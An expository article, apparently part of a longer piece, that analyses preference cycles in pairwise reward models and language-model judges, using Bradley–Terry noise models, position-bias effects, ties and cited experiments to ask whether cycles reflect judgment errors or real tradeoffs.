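# Preference cycles in reward models and AI judges: real tradeoffs or judgment errors?

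## What is a preference cycle, and which model comparators can produce one?

Language models now do much of the judging of other language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to turn a raw language model into a chatbot, a second model called a reward model grades the chatbot's responses, and training pushes the chatbot toward responses that earn higher grades. Developers also use general-purpose language models as judges, mostly to rank competing chatbots on open-ended questions with no answer key. Many of these reward models and judges take two responses to the same prompt and output which one is better. When such a model compares three responses in pairs, its verdicts may not form a ranking. It may pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, which is a preference cycle.

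*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sketches how this could happen with three responses that differ in rigor, vividness and richness. Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue. Response A carefully explains the physics of scattered light, with one decent image and few extra facts. Response B gives many facts about sunsets and other planets, gets the physics roughly right, and is dull. Response C opens with a memorable image of light bouncing like a pinball, includes some of the extra facts, and explains the physics imprecisely.

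| Response | Rigor | Vividness | Richness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | most | middle | least |
| B | middle | least | most |
| C | least | most | middle |

If the judge picks whichever response is better on at least two of the three qualities, A beats B on rigor and vividness, B beats C on rigor and richness, and C beats A on vividness and richness. Each verdict has a sensible reason, but a judge that rated the three responses about equally and picked at random could return the same verdicts.

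Researchers disagree about which explanation fits the cycles that real models produce. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, call the cycles they found sparse noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that noise around a single ranking cannot explain the cycles they found.

A *comparator* is a model that picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, either a pairwise reward model or a language model acting as a judge. A *triple* is three responses to one prompt, which make three pairs to compare. *Transitivity* means that A over B and B over C imply A over C. A *cycle* is a set of verdicts on a triple that violates transitivity (A over B, B over C, C over A). Statisticians call this a circular triad. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the smallest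 unit of inconsistency. This is a sound choice because, if a judge has compared every pair in a larger set, any longer loop of verdicts includes three responses that form a cycle.

### Two patterns out of eight

Each of the three pairs in a triple has two possible verdicts, so there are eight possible patterns. Six match the six ways of ranking three responses, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction. A judge that flipped a fair coin for every pair would therefore produce a cycle on 25% of triples and look transitive on the other 75%.

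Measured rates usually fall well below that. Gupta and Kumar had four language models compare summaries of the same document for coherence, and found cycles on 0.8% to 4.1% of triples on average, depending on the judge. Rates varied widely between documents. One judge, Mistral-Small-3.1, reached 30.4% on its worst document, or 17 of the 56 triples that eight summaries make. Coin-flipping would give 14 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3, so the judge's verdicts on that document were no more consistent than random ones.

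Other published rates are hard to compare directly because their denominators differ. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences over long answers, reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. It also classes some triples as untestable, because if B beats both A and C, the verdict on A and C cannot complete a cycle. If the rates leave such triples out, the chance level is higher than 25%, since once A has beaten B and B has beaten C, a coin flip on A and C completes a cycle half the time. Yu and colleagues report a much higher 67.96% for the judge Qwen2.5-Max, but that is the share of responses involved in any inconsistent group, ties included, when seven chatbots answer each question.

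Allowing ties can greatly increase the measured rate of intransitivity. If a judge may also call a draw, 14 of the 27 possible patterns for a triple break transitivity (for example, A ties with B and B ties with C, yet A beats C), so answering at random among win, loss and draw would fail on 52% of triples. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured violations among three closely matched chatbots. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 8.45% of prompts showed a violation when near-even verdicts counted as ties, and 2.86% when they did not. For the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate fell from 20.87% to 1.99%, so most of its apparent intransitivity came from comparisons it could not decide.

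### Choice probabilities, and cycles that last

A comparator can give different verdicts on the same pair. Language models generate text by sampling, so a judge that writes out its reasoning first may reach a different verdict on a second run. The *choice probability*, p(A,B), is how often the comparator would pick A over B if the comparison were repeated many times. Researchers estimate it by repeating the comparison or, as Xu and colleagues did, read it from the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers.

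A *sampled cycle* is a cycle in one set of verdicts, and it may vanish when the comparisons are repeated. A *stable cycle* persists over repeated sampling and in both presentation orders. One round of verdicts is not enough to distinguish them. If all three choice probabilities are 0.5, a single round gives a cycle 25% of the time. If p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A) are all 0.9, the comparator has cyclic preferences, and a single round gives a cycle 73% of the time.

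However, repeating a comparison can make a near-guess look like a firm preference. Many evaluations set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. The model then gives nearly the same verdict on every run, even when the underlying probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49. Swapping the order of the two responses only partly checks for this problem.

A judge that produces no cycles can still be unreliable. Pokharel and colleagues separate consistency within a run from variation between runs. They imagine a method that draws a random ranking for each run and answers every comparison according to it. No run would contain a cycle, but different runs could disagree. At the other extreme, a method could repeat the same cycles in every run.

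Lasting cycles appear in real data. Chawla and colleagues gave language models moral dilemmas in which a runaway car must hit one of two people. They asked about every pair repeatedly, using four wordings and both orders. Over those repetitions, GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

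The standard model of choice probabilities is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each response a single score, s, and makes the choice probability depend only on the difference between two scores:

p(A,B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Under Bradley–Terry, equal scores give a choice probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three gives 0.95. Score differences add up, so any two choice probabilities in a triple determine the third. Xu and colleagues give an example that compares whole chatbots. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, GPT-4-Turbo's own responses won 50% of the time against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68% against Claude 3 Opus's. Bradley–Terry then predicts 68% for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus. The observed figure was 72%, a small departure that falls well short of a cycle. Bradley–Terry rules out stable cycles, but sampled cycles can still occur because individual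 verdicts are random.

Two less demanding rules don't use the formula. Under *weak stochastic transitivity*, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. *Strong stochastic transitivity* also requires the rate at which A beats C to be at least as high as the larger of the other two rates. A stable cycle breaks both rules. A comparator can also break only the strong rule, as when p(A,B) is 0.7, p(B,C) is 0.8 and p(A,C) is 0.6.

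### Which systems can cycle

A conventional reward model cannot produce a preference cycle unless responses tie. It gives each response a numerical score separately, and the response with the higher score is preferred. A cycle would require A's score to exceed B's, B's to exceed C's, and C's to exceed A's, which is impossible. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) points out that responses of different quality often receive the same score on a five-point scale, such as 4. If a program breaks each tie at random, it can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

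A reward model that gives each response a single number cannot produce a cycle, but one that gives each response several numbers can, even if it reads each response separately. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of this second kind, which outputs a vector, or list of numbers. In the simplest version, each response becomes an arrow on a flat surface, and the winner of a pair is, roughly, the one that lies a short turn clockwise of the other. Three arrows spaced evenly around a circle therefore form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. The researchers trained both kinds of model on preferences they had arranged in cycles, such as honest over truthful, truthful over helpful, and helpful over honest. The vector model correctly predicted 100% of the held-out comparisons on all four datasets, and the single-score model between 50.0% and 62.9%. If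 the three kinds of pair are equally common, no ranking can do better than 67%, because any ranking gets at least one pair in every cycle wrong.

Pairwise reward models and language-model judges can produce preference cycles. They take two responses together and return a verdict, and nothing in the computation makes the verdict on A and C consistent with the verdicts on A and B and on B and C. Such systems are becoming more common in training. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, describe a shift from reward models that output a score to generative ones, which write a judgment in words. They found that the generative kind ranked responses much better when both kinds learned from the same data.

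Combining scorers can produce cycles even when each scorer has none. Suppose three reward models each assign one fixed score per response, and a majority vote decides each pair. If the first model ranks the responses A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. This is the voting paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. When three voters rank three options at random, it occurs in one case out of 18. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, for three or more labelers with random rankings, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Averaging the three models' scores instead of counting votes would avoid cycles, because each response would again have a single score.

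The last source of cycles is noisy scoring. Some generative reward models grade one response at a time by writing a critique and then a score. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) treats that score as a random draw, because a second critique of the same response may end in a different score. A developer who scores each response once and reuses the result cannot get a cycle. But if each comparison uses new scores, A may beat B 7 to 6, B may beat C 7 to 6, and C may beat A 7 to 6.

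### Where a cycle may come from, and what follows

Cycles cause problems in both training and ranking. In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues reward each response according to how many others it beats. If a group consists of three responses in a cycle, each wins once and they all get the same reward. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, subtracts the group's average from every reward, leaving zero for all three, so the chatbot learns nothing from the prompt. Cycles also distort rankings when a benchmark compares every chatbot with one fixed opponent. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With A as the opponent, C ranks above B, even though B beats C. Xu and colleagues tried each of 20 chatbots as the fixed opponent, and only 20% of them kept the same rank throughout.

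The right response to a cycle depends on its cause. The simplest cause is sampling noise, where the comparator tends to prefer the same item each time it sees a pair, but chance flipped a verdict. Wang and colleagues correct for this by asking for each verdict several times and keeping the majority. If a cycle remains, they look for the ranking that overrides the fewest votes. If noise was the only cause, this recovers the order the comparator tends to prefer.

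Noise mostly affects verdicts on *near-ties*, pairs so close in quality that the choice probability is near one half. Yu and colleagues compare them to neighboring shades on a gradient from yellow to orange. A cycle among near-ties does little harm in itself, since any order of three nearly equal responses is about as good as another. But recording the verdicts as clear wins and training on them would be a mistake, because it would teach the model a distinction that barely exists. It would be more accurate to record a tie or leave the pair unlabeled.

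An *order effect*, also called position bias, is a change of verdict caused only by which response comes first. A comparator that always favored the first response would produce a cycle if the pairs were presented as A–B, B–C and C–A. Zhang and colleagues attribute this bias to the way language models process text in sequence, and note that shuffling the order during training reduces it but does not remove it. Prompt wording and the labels on the two options can also change verdicts. Such verdicts make poor training data because the bias comes from how the question is laid out rather than from the responses. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on reward models for image generation, notes that an order-dependent judge can give contradictory rewards for the same pair during training. The remedy is to ask in both orders and discard or average the verdicts that disagree.

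Some mistakes are consistent, so these checks do not remove them. A judge might catch a factual error in C when B states the correct fact, but miss the same error every time when A does not mention the subject. Swapping the order of the answers and repeating the comparison would not change that verdict, and majority voting would only make it look more reliable. Stability alone therefore does not show that a cycle reflects a real tradeoff. A lasting cycle over which of three cities has the most people, for example, can only be an error. Someone who suspects this cause needs an outside check on the content, because questioning the same judge further will not expose the mistake.

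Chawla and colleagues favor a *mixture of orderings*, the hypothesis that the comparator draws each verdict from one of several rankings, each free of cycles. The voting paradox can then occur within a single model. If the three rankings in the voting example each govern a third of the verdicts, then p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A) all equal two thirds, and the cycle is stable even though none of the rankings contains a cycle. A single reward fitted to these verdicts would blend several coherent points of view into one that may match none of them. It would make more sense to separate the rankings and decide which should count.

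A *tradeoff cycle* arises because different qualities decide different pairs, as with the three answers about the sky. More samples will not remove it, and there is no true order to find. Any ranking would overrule at least one judgment that had a reason behind it. The developer can explicitly set how much vividness a given amount of rigor is worth, which turns the qualities back into one score, or can drop the single score and train the chatbot on how its responses compare with other responses. Zhang and colleagues do the latter, with a method that maximizes the average log-odds of being preferred, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the choice probability, rather than the win rate. Both options waste effort if the cycle was only a near-tie.

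## How many cycles would mistakes on close calls produce by themselves?

Most work on AI judges assumes that cycles are noise around a single ranking, but Chawla and colleagues dispute this. To test the assumption, we need to know how many cycles noise alone would produce. Suppose the three responses in a triple have a true order, with A best and C worst, and the judge gets each verdict wrong with the same probability, e. Suppose also that the mistakes are independent, so an error on one pair doesn't change the chance of an error on another.

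A cycle can then arise in two ways. The judge may get A–B and B–C right but A–C wrong, which gives A over B, B over C and C over A. The probability of that is (1−e)²e. Or it may get A–B and B–C wrong but A–C right, which gives a cycle in the opposite direction with probability e²(1−e). The total is

cycle rate = (1−e)²e + e²(1−e) = e(1−e)

An error rate of 5% therefore produces cycles on 4.75% of triples, an error rate of 10% on 9%, and an error rate of 20% on 16%. At 50% the judge is choosing at random, and the formula gives 25%, as expected for random choices.

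Very low error rates are enough to explain the cycle rates that researchers have measured. Gupta and Kumar's averages of 0.8% to 4.1% for document summaries correspond to error rates of 0.8% to 4.3%.

### Using repeated comparisons to estimate the noise

Nobody can measure e directly on open-ended questions, because nobody knows the true order. But a researcher can ask the judge to make the same comparison twice. The two verdicts disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2e(1−e), twice the cycle rate. So if independent errors are the only cause of cycles, the cycle rate should be half the rate at which repeats disagree. A judge that changes its verdict on 10% of repeats should produce cycles on about 5% of triples. If it produces them on 15%, independent errors are not enough to explain them.

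The repeats need to show the responses in the same order, or the disagreement between them will include order effects. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), for example, defines a measure of instability that combines position bias with randomness, so it would overstate the noise here.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times at the default temperature. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict on that pair. If every comparison had that error rate, about 12% of triples would form cycles, more than most studies have found.

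This may be too high for ordinary use, because Yagubyan chose closely matched answers, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when the judges scored them separately. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so some of the changed verdicts are order effects. The experiment had only two answers per question, so it had no triples on which to check the prediction.

The rate also varied widely around the average from question to question, so a constant error rate describes judges like these poorly. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but about a quarter of questions exceeded 20%.

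### When the errors fall on close calls

The Bradley–Terry model makes errors more likely on near-ties. Suppose the scores of A, B and C are equally spaced, with a gap of d between neighbors. The judge gets each neighboring pair wrong with probability q₁ = 1/(1 + exp(d)), and gets A–C wrong with the smaller probability q₂ = 1/(1 + exp(2d)). Pokharel and colleagues derive the cycle rate by adding the same two possibilities as before:

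cycle rate = (1−q₁)²q₂ + q₁²(1−q₂)

| Gap d between neighbors | Error on A–B and on B–C | Error on A–C | Cycle rate | Half of repeat disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 26.9% | 20.8% | 22.2% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 11.9% | 12.7% | 16.6% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 7.6% |

Mistakes on close calls produce fewer cycles than the same number of mistakes spread evenly across pairs. With a gap of 1, the judge is wrong on 21.9% of verdicts on average and produces cycles on 12.7% of triples. If it were equally likely to be wrong on every pair, the same error rate would produce cycles on 17.1% of triples. This is because a single mistake creates a cycle only if it falls on A–C, the pair the judge is least likely to get wrong. If the judge gets only A–B wrong, its verdicts still form a ranking, with B first, A second and C third. The same is true if it gets only B–C wrong.

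In a Bradley–Terry triple, the cycle rate can be at most half the rate at which repeated comparisons disagree, and it reaches that limit only when all three responses are tied. A cycle rate well above the limit is therefore evidence against Bradley–Terry noise.

They are not evidence against every kind of noise, however. A judge might be unable to tell A from B, or B from C, and choose at random for each pair, but always correctly pick A over C. Repeated judgments would then disagree half the time on two of the pairs and never on the third, for an average of 33%. Half of that is 17%, but the judge would produce a cycle 25% of the time, whenever it picked both B over A and C over B.

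Mistakes alone can make a triple cycle mostly in one direction, so a lopsided direction isn't enough to show a real preference. Bradley–Terry does predict equal numbers of cycles in both directions, whatever the three scores are. The probabilities of the two directions differ by a factor of exp((s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A)), and the differences in the exponent add up to zero. But if the judge has the same error rate e on every pair, the direction that needs one mistake is more common than the direction that needs two, by a ratio of (1−e) to e. With 10% errors, nine out of ten cycles go the same way, even though the judge usually gets every pair right.

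### Noise that produces a stable cycle

Noise can even produce a cycle that remains after majority voting. Rubinstein and Segal (2011), in *On the Likelihood of Cyclic Comparisons*, study a decision maker who draws new values for both options in every comparison. A generative reward model that writes a new critique and score for every comparison would work the same way.

In their example, A gets a score of 4 one time in three and 1 otherwise. B gets 3 two times in three and 0 otherwise. C always gets 2. All three average 2, so they are tied. But A beats B five times in nine, B beats C two times in three, and C beats A two times in three. Averaging the scores would reveal the tie, but more verdicts would only confirm the cycle.

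A single round of verdicts on these three options produces a cycle 8/27 of the time, or 29.6%. Rubinstein and Segal prove that this is the maximum for any three options compared in this way. They also point out that a low cycle rate does not establish that a decision maker has a fixed ranking and makes occasional mistakes, because random procedures with no underlying ranking can produce few cycles too.

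### Do cycles increase as chatbots get closer in quality?

If mistakes on close calls cause cycles, cycles should be more common when the responses are similar in quality. Xu and colleagues tested this with 20 chatbots' answers to the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions. The judges were GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both at temperature zero. For each pair of answers, they queried each judge twice in each order and averaged the four probabilities.

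The study used four groups of three chatbots, chosen by their win rates on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. The most spread-out group had GPT-4o at 51.3%, Qwen1.5-72B at 26.5% and Mistral-7B at 14.7%. The closest group had Qwen1.5-72B at 26.5%, Claude 3 Sonnet at 25.6% and an early GPT-4 at 22.1%. The other two groups each had one large gap and one small gap. The table shows the share of prompts with a transitivity violation when probabilities between 0.475 and 0.525 count as ties, and the share with an actual cycle when they do not.

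| Gaps between the chatbots | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both large | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Large, then small | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Small, then large | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Both small | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the violation rate was roughly twice as high in the closest group as in the most spread-out one, and cycles rose from 2 prompts to 23. The groups with one small gap fell in between. Bradley–Terry predicts this ordering. For example, the predicted cycle rate is 2.8% when both gaps are 2, 8.3% when one is 2 and the other is 0.5, and 20.8% when both are 0.5. When Xu and colleagues extended the analysis to every group of three among the 20 chatbots, violations again peaked where both gaps were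 close to zero.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's violation rate, by contrast, was between 20% and 23% in every group, however far apart the chatbots were. Most of these violations involved ties, and actual cycles were far rarer than coin-flipping would produce, even though the total rate was close to the 25% expected from coin-flipping. Averaging over both orders left most of its probabilities near 0.5, but they still leaned slightly one way or the other. Xu and colleagues suggest that the lean came from fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers. Choosing the longer answer is a bad way to judge quality, but it never produces a cycle, because it ranks the answers by length. A low cycle rate therefore doesn't show that the judge can assess the responses.

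The GPT-4-Turbo results fit with cycles coming from mistakes on close calls, but they do not establish it. The win rates compare chatbots overall, and two chatbots with similar win rates can give very different answers to a particular prompt. Most of the 23 cycles in the closest group also involved a verdict that changed with the order of the responses. Tradeoff cycles should also be more common among similar chatbots, since no response in such a cycle can be better than the others on everything.

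Xu and colleagues also looked for cycles between whole chatbots, using win rates averaged over all the prompts. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, they found none among the 20 chatbots. When they instead used one randomly chosen query per comparison, a cycle appeared. Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. Noise is a likely cause of this cycle, since it doesn't appear in the full averages. However, real cycles could still exist on individual prompts, because a few that point in different directions would disappear in the average just as random ones would.

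Pokharel and colleagues present evidence that judges' mistakes do not depend on closeness in the way Bradley–Terry assumes. Under Bradley–Terry, if each new item extends the range of quality by the same step, the share of triples that form cycles should fall rapidly as the list grows, because most triples will contain items that are far apart in quality. But when they had three small open models prioritize people for housing or emergency care, the share stayed about the same as the number of people grew.

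But they varied the number by taking random subsets of the same people. A random subset has, on average, the same share of cycles as the full set, whatever caused the cycles. The line would be flat even if the judges followed Bradley–Terry exactly, so its flatness isn't evidence against Bradley–Terry.

### Tests on newer judges

The judges in Xu and colleagues' study are old. The GPT-4-Turbo version dates from November 2023, and GPT-3.5-Turbo is a generation older. Three studies from 2026 test newer models, but none uses chatbot responses.

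*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and four small open models on two sets of 200 texts. The judges compared school reading passages for ease of understanding, and student essays for quality. Human ratings showed which pairs in each set were close. GPT-5.4 mini picked the same passage in both presentation orders for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. All six judges were more consistent on distant pairs than on close ones, for both passages and essays.

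Brocai and Becker counted a pair as a tie if the verdict changed when the order was swapped. The cycle rate was then 0.0% for every judge on both sets of texts. This is a strict test, because a cycle needs three verdicts that all stay the same after the swap. In nearly all the remaining violations, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. They made up between 3.6% and 29.3% of triples. This pattern can be reasonable, as Brocai and Becker point out, because two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

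In *Representing license permissiveness with partial orders*, Oderinwale, Atkinson and colleagues (2026) used larger models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.5) to compare the permissiveness of 93 software licenses. About 1% of the 129,766 triples formed cycles. The models could also label two licenses equal or incomparable, which probably removed many of the close calls that would otherwise have caused cycles.

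*JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) gives the most direct comparison between cycles and noise. JEV, a commercial model released in September 2026, returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. It compared every pair among 80 survey responses, and 639 of the 82,160 triples (0.78%) formed cycles. When Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated 493 comparisons, the winner changed in 1.4% of them. Half of that is 0.7%, close to the cycle rate.

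The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 1.4% represents only about seven changed verdicts and the repeated comparisons used a different set of pairs from the 80-response test. JEV's instability is also concentrated on close calls. When Denney and DiGiuseppe swapped the order of the two responses, 84% of the changed verdicts came from the fifth of pairs on which JEV was least confident. If its random errors are concentrated in the same way, they should produce noticeably fewer cycles than the half rule gives, and noise might explain only part of the 0.78%.

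### Random mistakes and repeated mistakes

So far, we have assumed that mistakes are random on each run. If a judge instead makes the same mistakes on every run, and each pair independently has probability e of being misjudged, cycles occur at the same rate, e(1−e). But the same cycles then recur on every run, and repeated judgments of a pair never disagree.

Real judges probably make both kinds of mistake. Suppose a judge permanently misjudges 5% of pairs and also flips 5% of its verdicts at random. Each verdict then has a 9.5% chance of being wrong, so the judge produces cycles on 8.6% of triples. Repeats disagree 9.5% of the time, so by the half rule, random flips account for 4.75 percentage points of the cycle rate and the rest is unexplained. Taking the majority of many repeats would remove the random flips, but the permanent mistakes would still produce cycles on 4.75% of triples.

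Setting the temperature to zero has a similar effect. In Yagubyan's experiment, it reduced the share of verdicts against the majority from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. This made the verdicts more repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate. A judge that only slightly favors A over B, B over C and C over A could now produce the same cycle every time.

Random mistakes also affect how researchers should interpret differences between judges. *Who can we trust?* (2026) estimates the reliability of several judges on a set of document summaries and finds that less reliable judges produce more cycles, with a correlation of about 0.9. Noise would produce this pattern. But a model that gives each summary one score can only treat a cycle as noise, so a judge with firm, repeated cycles would also look unreliable.

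Pokharel and colleagues found a pattern that random mistakes do not easily explain. They compared the rankings their three judges produced over repeated runs. Qwen2.5-7B had the most cycles in three of the four datasets, but its rankings were the most stable from run to run in all four. If its cycles were mostly random, its rankings should have varied more than those of the other judges. Making the same mistakes in each run would explain both the cycles and the stability. However, the same triples may not have formed cycles each time, since a ranking can stay the same while individual verdicts change.

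A steady average cycle rate does not show that the same triples form cycles each time. If a judge makes random mistakes on 10% of verdicts and compares 1,000 separate triples twice, it will produce about 90 cycles on each run, but only about 8 triples will form a cycle on both. If it instead repeated the same mistakes, the same 90 or so triples would form cycles on both runs. The average is the same in both cases, so researchers need to check which triples form cycles on each run.

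Even then, the researchers need to allow for close calls. Suppose 360 of the 1,000 triples are three-way ties that the judge decides by coip flip, and it makes no mistakes on the others. There will again be about 90 cycles per run, but now 22 or 23 triples will form a cycle both times, about half of them in the same direction, because only the tied triples can form cycles. An overlap larger than 8 is therefore not enough to show that the cycles are stable. The researchers would have to estimate the three choice probabilities for each triple and check whether they really form a cycle.

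## How many cycles come from the order in which responses are shown?

A judge can produce cycles even if it makes no random mistakes and has no preference among the responses. Suppose it always picks whichever response comes first, and a program randomly orders each pair. Three responses form three pairs, which can be ordered in eight ways, and two of the eight produce a cycle. The cycle rate is 25%, the same as for a judge that flips a coin.

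This judge gives the same verdict every time if the order stays the same, unlike a coin-flipper. The half rule would therefore give a noise estimate of zero, and a researcher could mistake the cycles for firm preferences. Swapping the order exposes the problem, because the judge then picks the other response. Averaged over both orders, each response in a pair wins 50% of the time, so all three pairs are ties and no violation remains.

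The cycle rate also depends on how the program chooses the order. If it works down a list, showing A before B, B before C and A before C, a judge that always picks the first response shown will rank the responses in list order and never produce a cycle. If the program shows C before A instead, the same judge produces a cycle every time.

### Why a length bias is different

Suppose a judge scores A at 7, B at 6 and C at 5, but adds 3 points to whichever response comes first. The judge reads B before A, C before B, and A before C. B then beats A by 9 to 7, C beats B by 8 to 6, and A beats C by 10 to 5, so the three preferences form a cycle.

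Now suppose the judge instead adds 3 points to long responses, and only C is long. C then has 8 points, A has 7 and B has 6. The judge ranks them C, A, B, which puts the worst response first, but it cannot produce a cycle because each response has the same score in every comparison. The order bonus, by contrast, raises B's score against A but not against C.

The same argument applies to formatting, tone and anything else that adds a fixed amount to a response's score. The argument fails if the amount depends on the other response in the comparison. For example, if a judge considered length only when two responses seemed equally good, length would count in some comparisons and not in others, and cycles would become possible.

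Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add an order effect to the Bradley–Terry model. The log-odds that A beats B are

s_A − s_B + b if A comes first, and s_A − s_B − b if A comes second,

where b measures how strongly the judge favors the first position. A negative b means that it favors the second. With a gap of 2 between neighboring responses and no order effect, the cycle rate is 2.8%, as in the earlier table. If b is also 2 and each pair appears once in random order, the rate rises to 9.6%.

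In this model, averaging the probabilities from both orders always favors the response with the higher score, however large b is, so the averages cannot form a cycle. But Cai and colleagues point out that the averages no longer fit the Bradley–Terry formula. If b is 2 and neighboring scores differ by 1, A beats B 61% of the time on average, and B beats C equally often. Bradley–Terry would then predict that A beats C 71% of the time, but the actual average is 74%. A small departure from the formula after averaging is therefore not evidence of a tradeoff.

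An order effect is harder to separate from a real cycle if each pair appears in only one order. Cai and colleagues prove that b can still be estimated if the comparisons form a loop around which the order effects do not cancel. A triple always meets this condition, because three effects of equal size cannot add up to zero, whatever their directions. But the estimate relies on each response having one score. In a single triple, a judge with a real cyclic preference and no order effect would look the same as a judge with an order effect.

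Order effects can also make rankings less accurate without producing cycles. Cai and colleagues tested five order-sensitive judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-Small 3.2, on comparisons between chatbots. When all but 5% of the pairs appeared in one fixed order, rankings that ignored order predicted human preferences much less well. Rankings that included the order term still predicted them well.

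### Do cycles disappear when the judge sees both orders?

Xu and colleagues checked whether cycles and order effects occur on the same prompts. They called a prompt consistent if the judge favored the same response in both orders on all three pairs, and ambiguous if at least one verdict changed with the order. The table shows GPT-4-Turbo's results on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts for the three most closely matched chatbots. For each prompt, GPT-4-Turbo wrote the checklist, a set of yes-or-no questions about the responses.

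| Instructions to the judge | Consistent prompts | Cycles among them | Ambiguous prompts | Cycles among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict only | 217 | 1 | 588 | 22 |
| Verdict only, with checklist | 227 | 0 | 578 | 23 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 301 | 1 | 504 | 46 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, with checklist | 268 | 5 | 537 | 47 |

When the judge gave only a verdict, 3.7% of ambiguous prompts and 0.5% of consistent ones produced a cycle. Including violations that involve ties raises the count from 22 to 67 on ambiguous prompts but leaves it at 1 on consistent prompts. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias contributes to the violations. Because a few remain on consistent prompts, they also argue that the judge's own criteria can produce cycles, as in rock, paper, scissors, when the answers are close in quality.

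The split does not establish either conclusion. These cycles all come from probabilities averaged over both orders, so an order effect like the one in Cai and colleagues' model would have cancelled out. Changing the order is also most likely to change a verdict when the responses are close, so ambiguous prompts contain more close comparisons. Noise would produce more cycles on these prompts even if order caused none. The same problem affects another of Xu and colleagues' findings, that violations become more common as the judge's probabilities shift more after a swap.

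Cycles on consistent prompts can also arise by chance. Suppose a judge cannot tell three responses apart, and its verdict in each order is a coin flip. The two verdicts on a pair agree half the time, so all three pairs look consistent one time in eight. A quarter of those consistent triples form a cycle, which is one in 32 of all triples. If 160 of the 805 prompts were like this, we would expect five cycles on consistent prompts, which is the largest number in the table.

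A more direct test changes only how the judge sees the pairs. Xu and colleagues compared averaging over both orders with picking an order at random. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging reduced violations by 17% to 44%, depending on the group of chatbots. The reduction was smallest for the most closely matched group, where 68 prompts still had a violation, which implies about 82 with random ordering.

These percentages don't measure the share of cycles that order effects cause, because they include violations that involve ties, and averaging creates new ties when the two orders disagree. Averaging over several queries also removes some sampling noise.

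For GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging slightly increased violations. This judge changed at least one verdict on more than 96% of prompts, so it behaved much like the judge that always picks the first response. Its averages clustered around 50%, with some just inside the range that counted as a tie and others just outside it. That mixture produces many violations involving ties.

How researchers combine judgments from the two orders therefore affects how many violations they find. *TrustJudge* tested Llama-3.1-70B on small groups of responses. Recording a tie whenever the two orders disagreed produced violations in 15.22% of groups. Adding up the probabilities of a win, loss and tie across both orders and choosing the most likely outcome reduced this to 4.40%. Both methods showed the judge every pair in both orders, so the improvement came from handling disagreements differently.

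### Why did step-by-step reasoning increase cycles?

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, step-by-step reasoning raised the share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders from 60% to 71%, but the number of cycles also rose, from 23 to 47. If order effects caused most cycles, reducing those effects should have reduced cycles too.

Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws out criteria that the judge applies inconsistently. Another possible explanation is that reasoning makes the final probabilities more extreme. A judge that has just argued for A will usually give A a probability close to 100%. If it argues for B after the responses are swapped, the two probabilities average close to 50%, and tiny differences decide which response comes out ahead. A judge that answers immediately might give A 90% in one order and 40% in the other, and the average of 65% is still some evidence that it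 prefers A.

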